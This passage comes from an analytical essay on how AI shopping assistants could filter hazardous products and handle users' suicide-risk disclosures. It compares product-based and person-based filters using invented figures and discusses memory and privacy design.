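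The companies' rules show what the companies intend but are not evidence of how their assistants behave, since they include no figures for how many prohibited products get through. The 2020 audit of Amazon covered the website's listings, before any of these assistants existed. An audit of the assistants would have to include harmless products as well as prohibited ones, and record separately whether the assistant named each product, linked to it or offered to buy it. It would also need a large sample, because even if 300 searches for prohibited products produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The auditors should give the companies time to fix any failures before publishing, and leave product names out of the public version.

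### How a product-specific filter works

When a shopper asks for a strong cleaning product, the assistant may find a listing that gives only a brand name. The filter must first identify the substance. It can look for an ingredient list, a chemical registry number or a safety data sheet, in which the manufacturer describes the product's hazards. It then links every known name for the chemical, including trade names, to a single record.

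Next, the filter reads the concentration and the pack size. One label may give the concentration as a percentage by weight and another in grams per liter, so the filter has to convert them to the same unit. It also has to work out whether a stated weight refers to one container or the whole pack.

The filter compares the result with a restricted list. An entry for the cleaning product might cover concentrations above a certain level, sales to consumers and deliveries to particular states. An entry with only the chemical's name would be simpler, but it would block weak products suitable for home use.

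If the product matches an entry, the filter applies the action set for it:

| Action | When it is suitable | What an ordinary customer still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | The product has common household uses but is dangerous if misused | The product, with a reason to take care |
| Withhold the link | A safer form will do the same job | An explanation and a link to the safer form |
| Require a business account | Nearly all genuine buyers are laboratories or other workplaces | The product, after a check |
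| Decline the order | The law or the company's policy rules out consumer sales | An explanation and help with the original task |

In the example, the assistant could explain that it does not link to the full-strength cleaner and suggest a weaker one. The shopper can still do the job, and the assistant does not have to guess why they asked.

Google's checkout already lets merchants attach a safety notice of up to 1,000 characters, which it displays prominently. A notice such as "Not for eating" might have helped the man who bought sodium bromide. However, the notice appears only if the merchant supplies it, and only after the buyer has chosen the product. An assistant could show the same notice when it first recommends the product.

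The filter should run before the assistant writes its answer, so that a prohibited listing never reaches the model. It should run again immediately before payment, because both the listing and the restricted list may have changed. The second check is especially important for automatic purchases. A customer may ask Alexa to buy a product when its price drops to a certain level, which could take months, and a product that passed the first check may have been restricted by then.

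### How the filter can fail

Each step can introduce errors, which compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software identifies the substance in 95% of hazardous listings and finds a readable concentration in 90% of those, and that the restricted list contains 90% of the substances it should. If these errors are independent, the filter stops about 77% of hazardous listings (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9).

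Holding listings that give no concentration, instead of treating them as safe, would raise the figure to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. The hold would delay some harmless products, but not many if it applies only to substances already on the list. It would not affect a shampoo listing that omits a percentage.

Synonyms also cause errors, since one chemical can have a dozen names. A shared database of names and registry numbers would help if someone keeps it up to date. A language model could also read the full description and judge what the product is, which would help with listings with incomplete data. But the model may be wrong, so a trained employee should review cases where its judgment conflicts with the label.

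A list can also lag behind new hazards. Cases involving the curing salt were rising in US poison-center records by 2018, and researchers published the first reviews of them in 2021. Google (2023) announced its rule in March 2023 and applied it to ads and free listings from June 5. The Senate passed its bill more than three years later.

A company could act sooner by matching the action to the strength of the evidence. A handful of poison-center cases might justify a warning, which is easy to remove later. The company could wait to withhold links until medical examiners or toxicologists confirm the pattern. Each new entry should have a review date, or the list will fill up with products that are no longer a concern.

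It is unclear how much of the list a company should publish. Merchants need to know what they may not sell, and outsiders cannot assess a secret list. But a public list of substances chosen because people have used them for suicide would spread the information that WHO asks journalists to leave out. A company could publish the categories, criteria and number of entries, and share the full list only with merchants that sell chemicals and with independent auditors.

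### Comparing the two kinds of filter

A product-specific filter checks products against a list, while a person-based filter checks for signs that the user is at risk. The two make different mistakes, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 shopping requests, each from a different person, and 100 of those people are at risk of suicide. A person-based filter flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 90 people at risk and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags are at risk.

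A product rule covers 200 requests, 40 of them (one in five) from people at risk. It stops those 40 but also burdens 160 other customers, and it misses 60 of the 100 requests that come from people at risk.

The company could combine the filters in several ways. The table is based on the assumption that the person-based filter is as accurate for people who ask for listed products as it is for everyone else.

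| Filter | People at risk caught, out of 100 | Other people affected | Share of those affected who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-based filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Product rule | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Act if either filter is triggered | 94 | About 10,157 | 0.9% |
| Act only if both are triggered | 36 | About 2 | About 95% |
| Product rule for everyone, plus a person-based check on a wider list | 94 | About 360 | 21% |

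Acting when either filter is triggered catches four more people at risk than the person-based filter alone, but it affects more than 10,000 others. Requiring both filters to be triggered affects almost nobody by mistake, but it misses nearly two thirds of the people at risk. It also removes the protection that the product-based filter gives people who have disclosed nothing.

The last row uses two lists. The short list still applies to everyone. A wider list contains common household hazards, such as strong cleaning products and painkillers, and applies only to users whom the person-based filter has flagged. Suppose that 20,000 people who are not at risk ask for something on the wider list. The filter wrongly flags 1% of them, or 200, which raises the number of people affected who are not at risk to 360. If the remaining 60 people at risk also ask for something on that list, the filter flags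 54 of them, bringing the total number of at-risk people caught to 94.

This design catches as many people as acting on either filter, but it affects about 4% as many others because it ignores a flag when the user is buying something harmless, such as socks or a phone case. The flag can still influence the conversation, where the assistant might ask how the user is.

The result assumes that everyone at risk gives some sign the person-based filter could detect, but some people reveal nothing. If half of the 100 people at risk gave no sign and the filter caught 90% of the rest, it would catch 45, only slightly more than the product rule. It would still wrongly flag 9,999 people. The combined design would catch 67 people at risk instead of 94.

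The two filters may also miss the same people or different ones. Acting when either filter is triggered catches all 100 people if the ten whom the person-based filter misses all want products on the short list, but only 90 if none of them do. A company would have to measure this overlap rather than assume the errors are independent.

Counting people also treats every burden as equal. If 9,999 wrongly flagged users each spend 20 seconds answering a question, they lose about 56 hours in total. If the 160 customers affected by the product rule each spend 20 minutes setting up a business account, they lose about 53 hours. The time lost would be about equal, although even a short question about suicide could upset some people who receive it by mistake.

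And some of the 160 may benefit. Anyone among them who did not know that the product was poisonous has avoided a possible accident.

"Caught" in these figures means only that the assistant acted. Some people would buy the product elsewhere, so the number of deaths prevented would be much smaller than the number of people caught.

### When the order comes after the conversation

The comparison treats each request separately, but the most important sign of risk may have appeared days earlier. Someone might tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask it to order a hazardous household product on Thursday. If the assistant doesn't retain information between conversations, it will handle Thursday's request without the context from Monday.

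Shopping assistants can already carry information between conversations for commercial reasons. In an example from Amazon, a parent discusses a child's science project with Alexa on a home speaker and decides on a model volcano. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for project supplies without saying what the project is. Alexa uses the earlier conversation to recommend supplies for the volcano.

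An assistant could use the same memory to connect a user's disclosure with a later order. This matters more with same-day delivery, which leaves little time for a crisis to pass or for a relative to notice the parcel.

Memory can also increase the danger if the assistant uses it only to sell. It might remember that a user looked at a hazardous product but not that the user was in distress, then send an alert when the price drops. The families in *Scott v. Amazon* make a similar allegation about reminder emails. After a user discloses distress, an assistant should therefore stop promoting hazardous products the user has viewed and pause any alerts or automatic purchases involving them. The company only has to delete some product history to do this, so it doesn't need to keep a record of the disclosure.

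An assistant needs more sensitive data to carry the disclosure itself into later conversations. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, Alexa remembers conversations across the store, speakers, tablets and televisions for the logged-in profile. Customers can review their history. Amazon advises them not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they do not want it used for the stated purposes.

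That advice is reasonable for privacy, but it would leave the assistant unaware of the risk. A person who expects a disclosure to affect their shopping, or to appear in a history that a relative might read, has a good reason to say nothing. If many people react this way, long-term memory could reduce safety as well as privacy, because fewer people would disclose a risk and the assistant could not help the others during the conversation.

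Shared household profiles create another difficulty, because something a teenager tells the assistant could affect a parent's order for drain cleaner. If the assistant explained why, it might reveal what the teenager said. It could avoid this by giving the parent only the ordinary safety advice for the product, including to store it securely, which would also help the teenager.

A company could limit the data it keeps by saving a flag that means only "take extra care with hazardous products", rather than the conversation itself. The filter could read the flag, but advertisers, merchants and the company's recommendation system could not. The flag would expire automatically.

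Limiting the flag to hazardous products also means that mistakes affect fewer requests. In the earlier example, the person-based filter wrongly flagged 9,999 people. If each of them makes five more shopping requests before the flag expires, a flag that applied to everything would affect almost 50,000 requests. If 2% of those requests involve products on the wider list, the limited flag would affect about 1,000.

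Deciding how long the flag should last is harder. Many crises pass within hours, which favors a short period, but some people remain at risk for much longer. One of the four people in *Scott v. Amazon* died about ten weeks after the product arrived. Companies could study their own records to see how often users request a hazardous product a day, a week or a month after a disclosure, provided they removed identifying information. If nearly all such requests came within a week, companies would have little reason to keep the flag for a year.

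The assistant could also ask for the user's agreement, as a clinician does when drawing up a safety plan. It might ask, "Would you like me to leave dangerous products out of your shopping for the next month?" A user who agrees has chosen a form of means restriction and knows what the company will remember. If the user declines, they keep their privacy, and the assistant can still take the disclosure into account for the rest of that conversation.

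Even a well-designed memory works only within one company. If a person confides in ChatGPT and then shops on Amazon, the store has no record of the conversation. Warning the store about the customer's mental health would solve this problem but seriously endanger the customer's privacy, because the information could spread to merchants, payment services and anyone who breached their systems. When an assistant itself passes orders to a merchant, it is better for the assistant to stop the order without telling the merchant why. For purchases that begin at the store, protection has to come from the store's own product rules, which work without any knowledge of the buyer's history.
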